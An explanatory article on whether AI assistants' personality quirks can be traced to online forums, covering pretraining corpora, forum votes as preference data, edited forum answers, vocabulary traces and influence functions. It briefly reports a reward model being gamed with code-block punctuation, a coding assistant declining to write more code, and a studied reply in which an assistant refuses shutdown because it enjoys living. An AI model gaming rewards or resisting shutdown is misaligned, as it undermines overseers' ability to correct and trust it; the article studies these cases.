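# Can an AI assistant's personality quirks be traced to particular online communities?

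## What does it mean to say that a quirk comes from an online community?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have habits their developers didn't ask for, like repeating a favorite phrase, readily lecturing users, or being curt with beginners. Users often explain such a habit by naming an online community where people behave the same way, since the models learned from enormous amounts of web text. *Cursor told me I should learn coding* (janswist, 2025) describes a case from March 2025 in which the assistant in the code editor Cursor wrote about 800 lines of a racing game, then told its user to develop the rest of the logic himself. According to TechSpot, commenters on the technology site Hacker News guessed that the assistant had learned to respond this way from forums like Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions.

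Someone who guesses that a quirk comes from an online community could mean anything from that the quirk resembles how the community writes to that the community's writing caused it. Telling these claims apart takes some knowledge of how AI assistants are made.

### How an assistant is made

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it is trained to predict a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and its internal numbers are adjusted when it predicts badly. The result is called a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting how a forum discussion continues means modelling the participants' goals, writing styles and dispositions. A base model therefore has no settled manner, and can write as an impatient expert or a grateful newcomer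 depending on the text it is given.

One possible source of a quirk is post-training, the later stages of training, in which developers train the base model on dialogues between a user and the Assistant, the helpful character that the finished product presents. Some of this training uses example answers for the model to imitate. Some uses preference data, which show how people or another model compared or ranked different answers. Developers can use these data to build a reward signal, a score that the model learns to raise by trial and reward during reinforcement learning. Other reward signals come from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

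Rewards can produce habits by themselves. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI found one of its reward signals scored answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures above otherwise similar answers, and its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) describes tuning on preferences as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify. Quirks are matters of style and taste too, but outsiders can see little of this tuning. As of 2026, the RLHF Book notes, no open model has come with fully open human preference data. A forum-like habit in an assistant may therefore come from pretraining text, the example answers, the tastes of the people who ranked answers, or several of these.

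### Quirks, communities and norms

Here, a quirk is a recurring habit of style or conduct that the developer did not ask for. A single odd reply does not count, and neither does brevity when the assistant's instructions require it.

An online community is a group of people who gather in one place around a shared interest, such as a subreddit (a topical forum on Reddit). A community norm is a way of behaving that members expect of one another, rewarding those who follow it and punishing those who don't. They can do this formally, as when moderators enforce written rules, or informally, as when members vote. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (Koshy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes newcomers learning norms through both formal and informal feedback.

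A norm differs from a topic, which is what the community talks about, and from a dialect, which is the vocabulary and phrasing its members share. For example, r/askscience, where people ask questions about science, and its parody, r/shittyaskscience, have the same topic but very different norms. *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured what each of 13 subreddits approves of. A language model rewrote comments so that only one quality changed (turning "ty!" into "thank you" makes a comment more formal but equally grateful), and a second model, trained on real votes, predicted how the subreddit would score each version. The predictions favoured supportive comments more strongly in r/askscience than in the parody. The second model is only roughly accurate, picking the higher-scoring of two real comments about 74% of the time, but the contrast fits the two forums' stated purposes.

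The same study followed individual users from one forum to another and found that their manners changed with the forum. People who posted in r/wallstreetbets, a stock-trading forum known for profanity, wrote more politely and formally when they posted in r/stocks. If a language model is trained on both forums, its training data includes both styles from the same people, along with cues about which forum each post came from.

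Dialect is harder to separate from norms, because researchers commonly use vocabulary as a proxy for norms. Koshy and colleagues modelled each comment as a bag of words from a list of 1,300, which can show that a member has adopted the group's language but not whether the member is patient with beginners. *Legends* (2020), a study of folklore on Reddit, cites an experiment in which style identified a subreddit better than topic did. Style here includes favourite words as well as manners, so a test that matches an assistant's prose to a forum's may detect only shared vocabulary.

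A model can learn facts from a forum without picking up its members' manners. It might learn from a programming forum how to sort a list and what the members' abbreviations mean, while the Assistant built from it never tells anyone to search before asking. The model can also learn to predict those manners without the Assistant adopting them. If a base model continues a forum thread with a convincing scolding, that shows it can predict scolding, but a claim about quirks is about whether the Assistant itself scolds people.

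### Four claims of rising strength

In its weakest sense, "it got that from Stack Overflow" means *resemblance*, that the assistant behaves as members of the forum do. To establish this, someone has to score the assistant's answers, the forum's posts, and other kinds of writing by the same standard. Without the other writing, no one can tell whether the assistant resembles schoolteachers or software manuals just as closely. Even a real resemblance can have a more direct cause than the forum. In the Cursor case, someone replying on janswist's thread in the company's voice explained that the user had apparently pressed a button for a mode in which Cursor forbids the model to write code.

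A stronger claim is *presence*, meaning that the forum's text was in the training data. The evidence for it is the data itself or the developer's record of it. Presence makes it possible that the forum caused the quirk, and it is often the only part of that explanation people check. But a model trained on much of the public web was trained on the courteous forums too, so presence alone doesn't show which forum the quirk came from.

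The next possible meaning is *influence*, which is when the forum's text measurably pushed the model towards the behaviour. One way to estimate this is with an influence function, a formula for how a model's behaviour would change if one training document counted for slightly more or less. The result depends on which change to the data is considered and how the behaviour is measured. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed the effects exactly for an image classifier simple enough to allow it. Ranking the training examples by the effect of removing each one gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving each one more weight. Changing the measure of the behaviour also changed the order in some cases. Anyone who says that a forum influenced an assistant's gatekeeping (treating newcomers as people who must prove they deserve help) therefore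 needs to define gatekeeping in a way that a program can score, and to specify which change to the data they mean.

The strongest claim is *dependence*, meaning that the behaviour would vanish or weaken without the forum's text. This is what most people seem to mean when they say that a trait comes from somewhere. Researchers can test dependence directly with a removal test, in which they retrain the model without the text and check for the behaviour again. They also need a control model retrained without an equal amount of other text, since any large deletion may change a model somewhat. Li and colleagues observe that such retraining is often prohibitively expensive for large language models. This largely explains why claims of dependence usually rest on evidence for something weaker.

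In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) show on a small scale how one of these claims can be true without another. They trained a model that makes predictions from tables of data, using 5,000 artificial tasks, each with a full record of how it was generated. They then ranked the tasks by estimated influence, deleted some, and retrained from scratch for the same number of steps. Deleting the top 5% lowered the model's average score on real tasks by 0.013, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Deleting a random 5% lowered it by 0.002, give or take 0.004. So the top-ranked tasks mattered more than random ones, though the effect was small.

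Origin and effect did not match as closely. Some of the tasks contained a planted shortcut, a misleading clue that makes the right answer look easy. When the researchers used two estimation methods to find which tasks lay behind the model's behaviour on shortcuts, shortcut tasks appeared at the top of TracIn's list at 1.81 times their ordinary frequency, against 1.60 for the influence function. Yet among the shortcut tasks, deleting the ones TracIn ranked highest made less difference. So even if a list of influential documents were full of posts from the suspected forum, this result is a reason to retrain the model without those posts before concluding that they caused the quirk. The experiment involved no chatbot and no forum, so it can only illustrate the logic.

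Posts can also influence a quirk that doesn't depend on them, because training examples often duplicate one another. If a thousand posts show the same habit, deleting a hundred may change nothing, even though the model learned the habit partly from those hundred. Each post's influence may also be too small to measure even when the whole collection matters a good deal.

Chance in training also makes it harder to trace a quirk in one particular assistant. Two training runs on identical data produce somewhat different models, for instance because the models see the documents in a different order. *MAGIC* (2025), a paper on attribution methods, points out that the standard methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how a specific existing model would have behaved if it had been trained on different data.

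Some experiments add text to a model's training instead of removing it. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) gave copies of one base model, Llama-3-8B, further training on text from different fields such as law and biomedicine, sampling the same amount from each source collection. They then gave each copy a multiple-choice personality test and found different profiles. Experiments like this can show that a body of text can shift a trait, but not whether an assistant already on the market got its trait from that text or from something else with the same effect.

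### A worked example

Suppose a forum supplies 2% of a training corpus and 5% of its posts contain gatekeeping, compared with a rate of 0.5% in the rest of the corpus. Gatekeeping is then ten times as common on the forum as elsewhere in the corpus, and a reader who noticed the habit in an assistant would naturally suspect the forum as its source.

Of every 100,000 documents in this corpus, 2,000 come from the forum, and 100 of those contain gatekeeping. Of the other 98,000, 490 do. The forum therefore accounts for 100 of the 590 gatekeeping documents, or about 17%. Deleting the forum would lower the rate of gatekeeping in the corpus from 0.59% to 0.5%. At these rates, the forum would have to make up about 9% of the corpus to supply half of the gatekeeping text.

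A reader who suspects the forum is confusing how likely a forum post is to gatekeep with how likely a gatekeeping document is to come from the forum. A small forum can supply only a small share of all gatekeeping documents even if most of its posts gatekeep.

A forum's share of the gatekeeping documents still doesn't measure its influence, and that share depends on which documents are counted. A model's predictions are sensitive to context, so its answer to a beginner's programming question may depend more on other texts that answer such questions than on recipes or court rulings. If the forum makes up 40% of those texts, and the two rates are the same as before, its share of the gatekeeping there rises to about 87%. The evidence that a quirk comes from a forum is therefore stronger when the quirk appears only on the forum's own subject than when it appears everywhere, so a useful first check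 is whether the assistant also gatekeeps about cooking.

### Why a trait may have no single source

Some habits are common to nearly every community. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) used a language model to label what made 16,000 highly upvoted comments appealing. The comments were split equally across 80 large subreddits and two years, 2016 and 2022. In the 2016 sample, humour and concision were among the rewarded qualities in all 80 subreddits, so an assistant's terseness could hardly be traced to any one of them. In the 2022 sample, concision was rewarded in between a quarter and three quarters of the subreddits, so the set of possible sources depends on when the text was collected. The exact counts are uncertain, since human checkers agreed with 77% of a sample of the labels.

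Prohibitions are widely shared too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) uses eight norms that the vast majority of popular subreddits share. But Goyal and colleagues found dozens of values that appeared in fewer than a quarter of the communities they studied. A quirk that matched one of those values would narrow down the possible sources far more than one that matched a common norm.

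Communities also pick up language from one another. When Koshy and colleagues modelled comments from 112 subreddits, their best model treated each member's language as a mixture of the group's own and that of other subreddits where the member had recently posted. It did only modestly better than a model in which everyone conforms fully to the group, so the group's own language counted for most. Still, a file of one forum's posts contains some habits from other forums, and deleting it leaves examples of that forum's own habits in posts elsewhere.

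The model may also combine influences into a manner that no community has. Marks and colleagues propose that training an Assistant to produce some answer makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer, including in ways the training never addressed. For example, an assistant rewarded in post-training for insisting on good programming practice might come to resemble a strict instructor, a type drawn from tutors, textbook authors and forum regulars, and start telling beginners to do their own work. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. If it holds in such a case, a removal test on any one forum could find almost no effect, even though forum posts were part of what the model had learned about strict instructors.

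## How does text from forums get into an assistant?

Forum data can enter an assistant's training as pretraining text for the model to predict, as votes that show which answers people liked, or as example answers for the model to imitate. How much of a community's manners remains in the data depends on the route. Pretraining posts keep their authors' tone. Votes record only members' judgement of the posts, and developers often edit example answers until they no longer sound like a forum.

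### Posts as pretraining text

OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, reasoning that a link people had voted for was probably worth reading. The corpus included the linked pages but not the Reddit discussions about them, so Reddit users contributed mostly by choosing other people's writing.

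Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) used a similar method for part of *The Pile*, an open training corpus: pages chosen by Reddit votes made up about 10% of it. Another 6.6% came directly from forums: Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow; comment threads from Hacker News; and chat logs from channels about the Ubuntu operating system.

Developers want forum text largely because people on forums talk to one another. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) expect threads of questions and replies to help a model follow a conversation. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) similarly justifies including the Ubuntu logs by noting that many people use language models for chat. Text collected for this purpose also contains the participants' manners.

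Copyright also affects which communities' text a model is trained on. Kandpal and colleagues accepted only text in the public domain or under an open licence, so they included Stack Exchange, the Ubuntu logs and discussions attached to software projects on GitHub. They left out a Hacker News dataset because they weren't confident that its licence came from the copyright holders.

More recent open corpora list fewer forums by name. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) shows that version 1.6 of Dolma, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, still had a separate Reddit portion. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later model from the institute, whose main pretraining corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, has no separate forum source. *SwaFlow* (2026), which reused that corpus, lists 76% of it as web crawl and the rest as academic PDFs, code, mathematics and a little Wikipedia.

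But the crawl itself contains forums. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort pages by format and applied it to a cleaned sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The sample had 200 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. The table compares their result with the forum sources listed for open corpora. Shares are measured in bytes for the Pile and in tokens for the others.

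| Corpus | Forum text | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Gao and colleagues) | Stack Exchange | 5.13% |
| | Ubuntu chat logs | 0.88% |
| | Hacker News | 0.62% |
| Dolma v1.6 (*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*) | Reddit | 2.9% |
| Cleaned Common Crawl sample (Wettig and colleagues) | Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% |
| | Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% |
| Dolma 3 Mix (*Olmo 3*) | None listed separately | Unknown |

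If the web portion of Dolma 3 Mix resembled that sample, forums and comment sections would make up about 7% of the corpus. The true figure depends on how the developers filtered the crawl. Wettig and colleagues tested two popular quality filters on their sample. One, which favours educational pages, cut the combined share of forums and comment sections from 9.1% to 5.6%. The other, DCLM-fasttext, raised it to 15%. Olmo 3's developers based their filter on DCLM's approach, so the forum share of their corpus may be closer to 11%. Developers can also choose a higher share. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) trained small experimental models on a mixture containing 11.9% Reddit text.

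The DCLM filter probably favours forums because of the examples used to train it. These are mostly conversations with GPT-4, but they also include answers from r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit where people explain things in simple terms. The filter scores pages by their resemblance to these examples. Olmo 3's developers used the same two kinds of examples, added more chatbot conversations, and then repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. So the members of one subreddit helped determine which pages appeared most often in the model's training data, whether or not their own posts were among them. The subreddit's manners may have had little effect on the scores, since DCLM's filter uses only words and pairs of words and could be responding to explanatory vocabulary.

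Comments underneath ordinary web pages are less likely to reach a corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 crawled pages they checked. They replaced real comments with short test comments and ran the pages through a standard tool that extracts plain text, and 71.9% of the test comments remained in the extracted text. Filters modelled on Olmo 3's then passed 7.2% of the pages with real comments. Multiplying the three rates suggests that about one crawled page in 570 contributes comments to the corpus.

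This is compatible with the much higher figure from Wettig and colleagues, because they measured shares of the text left after cleaning and counted whole pages of discussion. Most other pages fail the filters too. Olmo 3's first round alone removed 84.6% of the crawled documents. The filters also score each page as a whole, so a rude comment below a good article can get through.

These figures don't show how much text came from any one community. The sample that Wettig and colleagues sorted included pages from more than 14 million websites, and a subreddit is only part of one website. The previous section assumed a hypothetical forum known to make up 2% of the corpus, but that share isn't known for almost any real forum.

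Some forum posts reach a model only after another model has rewritten them. After the main pretraining, Olmo 3 went through midtraining, a shorter stage on more selective data. For this stage, the developers chose academically relevant subreddits and had GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and comments as multiple-choice questions. These made up 5.9% of the midtraining text. In a small trial, adding such questions raised scores on a group of knowledge tests by more than two points over training on web text alone. Multiple-choice questions preserve little of how a forum's members treat each other.

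For closed models, most of the public evidence comes from commercial deals. Kandpal and colleagues note that the number of websites blocking AI companies' crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023. Forums then began to sell access. In February 2024 Reddit licensed its content to Google for about $60 million a year, according to Reuters, and in May it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Stack Overflow made deals with the same two companies in the same two months. These contracts show that the companies could obtain the posts, but not which models they trained on them or what share of the training data the posts made up. Part of the deals' value is also that an assistant can look up recent posts while it answers.

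Models that anyone can download are often no better documented. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) complain that most such releases disclose little about their training data beyond the total number of tokens. They list every source dataset for their own model, but none of the seven categories in their overview, such as English web, code and mathematics, is specifically for forums. Even with full records, someone would have to sort the web pages to find out how much forum text the model was trained on.

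### Votes as preferences

On most forums, members vote on each other's posts, and developers can use those votes as free preference data. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) did this at Anthropic, which later released Claude. They were training preference models, which give each answer a score that can serve as a reward signal. Human comparisons are expensive to collect, so they trained these models first on millions of forum votes and then on smaller sets of more specific comparisons.

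For Stack Exchange, researchers gave each answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added one point if the asker had accepted it. Answers with a negative vote count got −1. The researchers then paired answers to the same question that had different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better.

Suppose one answer has 30 upvotes and another has 3, but the questioner accepted the second. The first scores 5 and the second scores 3 (2 for its upvotes and 1 for being accepted), so the training pair ranks the popular answer above the one the questioner chose. A third answer with 35 upvotes would also score 5, so it could not be paired with the first.

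The preference model gives the more upvoted answer a score *g* and the less upvoted one a score *b*, and training reduces log(1 + e^(*b* − *g*)). This is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the more upvoted answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. The model therefore learns to give high scores to whatever distinguishes the answers that forum members upvoted, which could be accuracy but could also be length, confidence or tone.

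Askell and colleagues made 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange in this way. They made another 1.1 million from Reddit, each consisting of two comment threads that were identical except for the last comment. They used only the 50 subreddits they believed had the best data, including r/askscience, r/relationship_advice and r/programming. They left out r/AmItheAsshole because it overlapped with one of their tests. Members of that forum judge one another's conduct, so it might otherwise have been suspected of making a chatbot preachy.

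Starting with forum votes helped the preference models learn later tasks from fewer examples, but the forums' precise rankings hindered this learning. The models did better when the researchers turned each ranking into judgements of whether an answer was good or bad. With 500 pairs of examples for a later task, this improved accuracy by about five percentage points on average. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model trained on detailed rankings has to unlearn some of them when a new task requires a different ranking. If so, later training can remove some of the preferences a model learned from a forum. The researchers' tests covered tasks such as judging summaries and ethical scenarios, so they don't show whether the models kept any of a forum's manners.

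A comment's score also depends on how many people saw the post, and early comments have longer to collect votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released in 2023, corrects for this timing advantage by counting a comment as preferred only when it outscored one that had appeared earlier. The dataset contains 385,000 comparisons between comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Humour and agreement with the majority can still win votes, however.

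StackLLaMA, a 2023 demonstration by the AI company Hugging Face, used forum data in every step of making an assistant. The developers trained LLaMA, a model from Meta, on Stack Exchange questions and answers. They then trained a reward model on pairs of answers, using the scoring rule from Askell and colleagues, and used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA to write answers that the reward model scored higher.

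Occasionally the scores jumped, and the developers found that the model was filling its answers with the repeated punctuation marks that open a block of code. They explained that answers containing code usually rank higher on Stack Exchange, and that the reward model had learned to give the marks themselves high scores. This is an unusually direct link between a forum's votes and an unwanted habit, but it rests on the developers' explanation rather than a removal test. The habit was also a formatting fault that did not resemble a personality trait.

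Votes reveal very little about some community norms. A pair compares only replies that members posted, so if every reply to a beginner is curt, a model can't learn from the votes whether patience is better or worse. Gatekeeping may also happen before anyone answers, as when moderators close a question. Askell and colleagues skipped questions that lacked two answers with different scores, so a question closed without answers would contribute nothing. A preference model trained on such data might learn that a forum's members prefer thorough answers without learning that they turn newcomers away.

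### Forum answers as examples

Developers can also have a model imitate forum answers directly. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a large LLaMA base model into an assistant with only 1,000 examples. They took 400 of these from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit for short fiction. They wrote most of the rest themselves, in a uniform tone they considered suitable for an assistant.

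"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes how researchers filtered and edited online text so that their model would not sound like a forum member. From Stack Exchange, they took only top answers with a score of at least ten. They discarded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or mentioned other answers or the site itself. They removed links and images but kept lists and code blocks. In the wikiHow articles, they changed the usual opening words "This article" to "The following answer".

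These rules remove much of a forum's manner but keep its information. A one-line reply fails the length rule even if it's correct, so these examples can't have taught the model to be terse. A reply complaining that another member has already answered the question would probably fail the rule against mentioning other answers. But a long, condescending answer in the second person could pass every automatic check, because condescension is harder to detect than length or a mention of other answers.

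Zhou and colleagues observed that witty or sarcastic comments on Reddit often win more votes than serious, informative ones, so they selected more carefully there and picked the stories by hand. They didn't trust the top answers on r/AskReddit, a general question forum, so they took only questions from it and used them to test the finished model. A reward model trained on Reddit votes as preference data, without such checks, would learn to prefer jokes to serious answers.

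The researchers also tested whether their filtering mattered by training one smaller model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT then rated the helpfulness of each model's responses from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered answers scored about half a point higher. The filters covered both quality and style, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from removing the forum's style.

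Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that the examples it is trained on afterward mainly teach it which style and format to use. If they are right, a forum could supply much of what an assistant knows about programming, while a few hundred edited answers set the tone of its explanations. A small batch of badly chosen forum answers could then affect an assistant's manner more than millions of posts in the pretraining text.

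### How can an outsider tell that a forum was in the data?

When a developer publishes nothing about its training data, outsiders can look for traces that only certain text could have left. These traces can show that a community's text was present at some stage of training, but none of the methods below measures an effect on an assistant's personality.

One kind of trace is unusual knowledge. In 2023, fan-fiction writers noticed that Sudowrite, a writing tool that used OpenAI's GPT-3, knew the conventions of the Omegaverse, a setting invented by fans in which characters belong to a hierarchy loosely based on wolf packs. These conventions are so specific that the model must have learned them from text about the genre. That text could have been fans' stories on sites such as Archive of Our Own, commercial novels in the genre, or articles and encyclopedia entries about it.

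GPT-2's vocabulary includes tokens for two Reddit usernames, "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan". Both users posted on r/counting, a subreddit whose members take turns posting the next whole number. Before training a model, developers choose its tokens by running a program over a large sample of text. The program starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often, so a string that appears often enough becomes a token of its own. Common English words become tokens this way, and so did the two usernames.

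Researchers came across these tokens in January 2023 while studying GPT-3, which used the same vocabulary. When they asked the model to repeat one of the names, it often produced something unrelated. This was probably because the text used to build the vocabulary included pages from r/counting, where the same few names appeared often enough to get their own tokens, but the text used to train the model rarely included those names.

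The names are strong evidence that r/counting was in the vocabulary sample. But if the usual explanation is right, their odd behaviour is also evidence that the forum was largely missing from the training text. The researchers traced other malfunctioning tokens to a Japanese mobile game, Minecraft error logs and the code of online shops. These sources are all repetitive, so a strange token is a poor guide to which communities matter most to a model. Even if GPT-3 had been trained on all of r/counting, most of that text would have been numbers.

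The rest of the vocabulary also gives clues about the text it was built from. The program joins the most frequent pair first, so the order of its choices roughly shows how common different strings were. In 2024, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI used this order to infer the mixture of text behind a vocabulary. They estimated that about 60% of the text behind GPT-3.5's vocabulary was computer code. The method needs samples of each suspected kind of text, and it works best when the kinds differ a lot, as English and Python do. Two English-language forums use mostly the same common strings, so it would be hard to distinguish a patient forum from a rude one this way. As with the r/counting evidence, developers may also build the vocabulary from different text than they use to train the model.

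Anyone can search the training data of open models. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's models and finds long passages that also appear word for word in the training data. A user who was scolded by the model could check within seconds whether the same sentence occurs in a forum post. But a match doesn't show that the model got the sentence from that post, since it could have produced the same words after learning from thousands of similar posts. The lack of a match doesn't rule out the forum as a source either, because a model can pick up a tone without copying a sentence.

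Searches also depend on having the right text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counted set phrases in the Pile and in Dolma v1.7. It used Dolma as a stand-in for the training text of the model OLMo 2, so its rates for that model are approximate. The study also searched OLMo 2's preference data, but it counted preferred and rejected answers together. A search like this could find a forum's favourite put-down hundreds of times even if it appeared only in rejected answers, which developers include to teach the model what not to say.

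## How do influence functions connect a behaviour to training documents?

Running a separate removal test for each of millions of forum posts would take far too much computation. An influence function instead estimates the results from the existing model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

### From removing a document to a formula

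A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. The loss on a document measures how badly the model predicts the text, and equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that text. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over all documents as low as possible.

Researchers must express the behaviour as text, which they call the query. To study scolding, they could use a beginner's question as the prompt and a scolding reply as the answer. If removing a document raises the loss on that reply, the model has become less likely to scold, so the document supported the behaviour.

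The estimate uses gradients and a Hessian. A document's gradient has one number for each parameter, giving how fast the loss on that document would rise if the parameter increased slightly. The Hessian, written H, is a table of how the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters change. A large number on its diagonal means that changing the corresponding parameter would quickly worsen the model's predictions across the training data.

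Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the formula from the effect of leaving one document out. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. At the end of training, the model is at a low point of the average loss. The gradients of all the documents cancel out, so no small change to the parameters would help.
2. Removing one of the *n* documents upsets this balance. The remaining gradients now average −g(document)/*n*, and the parameters move until the gradients cancel out again.
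3. H converts a movement of the parameters into a change in the gradient, so its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the change in the gradient back into a movement. The parameters move by H⁻¹ g(document)/*n*.
4. Multiplying this movement by the query's gradient gives the change in the loss on the answer.

Researchers usually leave out *n* because it is the same for every document. The score is then g(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document), where the raised T means that the two lists, g(query) and H⁻¹ g(document), are multiplied number by number and the products added.

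A positive score means removing the document would raise the loss on the answer, so the document made the answer more likely. A negative score means the document made the answer less likely. Some papers use the opposite sign. For example, *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) puts a minus sign in front of the formula, so its positive scores mark harmful training examples.

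### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient of a scolding reply is (2, 1). The Hessian H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so H⁻¹ has ¼ and 1 on its diagonal. Document A has the gradient (4, 0), so its score is 2 × ¼ × 4 + 1 × 1 × 0 = 2. The table also shows the scores from multiplying the gradients directly, without H⁻¹.

| Document | Gradient | Score | Score without the Hessian |
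|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 2 | 8 |
| B | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0.5 | −1 |

If the model had 100 training documents, removing A would raise the loss on the reply by about 2/100, or 0.02, making the reply about 2% less likely.

Document C slightly encouraged scolding, but a simple comparison that leaves out the Hessian makes it look as if C discouraged it. C's effect on the first parameter made the reply less likely, and its effect on the second made the reply more likely. The simple comparison comes out negative because the reply is twice as sensitive to the first parameter. But the other training documents keep the first parameter close to its present value, so removing C would hardly move it. The second parameter moves four times as easily, which is enough to make C's overall influence positive. Document A is only a third more influential than B, but the simple comparison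 makes it look more than five times as influential.

### How researchers make the calculation affordable

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian, H, with a billion times a billion entries, which is far too large to compute or invert. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. The loss may then be flat or curve downwards in some directions, which can make H⁻¹ meaningless. Researchers therefore use an approximation of H that has no downward curvature, and add a small constant to its diagonal, a step called damping.

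These repairs slightly change what the score measures. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain that it now approximates how the trained model would change if a document had slightly more weight, with a penalty for moving away from the model's current parameters and predictions. Because the scores describe small changes to one trained model, they may be a poor guide to a model trained from scratch on different data.

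Gradient similarity, or GradSim, is the approximation that takes the least compute. It leaves out the Hessian, as in the last column of the table, and needs only one gradient for each document and each query.

K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) estimates the Hessian but treats each layer of the network as independent of the others. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming signals are statistically independent of the gradients at the layer's output. It can then replace the layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million parameters, K-FAC needs two tables of a million entries each instead of one with a trillion. EK-FAC, the version Grosse and colleagues used, keeps the directions that K-FAC identifies and remeasures the curvature along each one, which takes another pass over the data.

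TrackStar first compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. It then estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients, giving less weight to directions in which the gradients are generally large and to those that the queries share. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length so that a few documents with huge gradients don't rank highest for every query. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and searched its training corpus of 160 billion tokens, without first narrowing the search to documents that shared words with the query.

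A more faithful Hessian doesn't always produce a better ranking. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained a small reward model on about 8,500 human comparisons of summaries, then removed the training examples that each method rated most helpful. Removing gradient similarity's top 30% reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while removing influence functions' top 30% left it at about 56%. Influence functions did better at finding harmful examples, where gradient similarity did no better than random choice. But removing the worst 10% improved accuracy by only 1.5%, within the margin of error. The study used one small dataset, so it's unclear whether the same would hold for forum votes.

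### The first use on large language models

Before 2023, the largest models studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four Anthropic language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

EK-FAC gave the researchers an approximation of the Hessian, but they still needed a gradient for every passage they wanted to score. Computing gradients for the whole training corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining the model. Instead, they chose 10,000 passages that shared words with the query. Because this would miss passages that expressed the same idea in other words, they also scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens each, computing each passage's gradient once and comparing it with dozens of queries.

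In one query, a user asked an assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refused, adding that it enjoyed living and learning. In the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of text with this reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and wants to know why the crew must leave. The next described a man close to death in a desert. Both passages were stories about wanting to survive rather than online arguments about AI.

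Many passages contributed to each answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a passage in the training data made the answer about 2.7 times as likely, but even scores above 0.1 were rare. If quirks arise in the same way, a single forum post is unlikely to explain them.

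Passages had a substantial influence only if text resembling the prompt came before text resembling the answer. A thread in which a beginner asks a question and a regular replies with a scolding has this order. A complaint that quotes the scolding before explaining the question reverses it, so it might contribute little to a model's habit of scolding.

Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only in base models, although some of the answers they studied came from a larger, post-trained model. They note that their scores can help explain how the model became able to give a reply before post-training, but not why the post-trained assistant gives that reply rather than another. For an assistant that scolds users, the second question may matter more, because almost any base model trained on the web can produce a scolding.

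### Adding up influence by website

To connect a behaviour with a forum, researchers have to combine the scores of all the forum's posts. The formula treats the effects of small changes as additive, so the estimated effect of removing a group of documents is the sum of their scores. A large website can have a large sum just because it supplies a lot of text, so researchers also have to compare the sum with the site's share of the training tokens.

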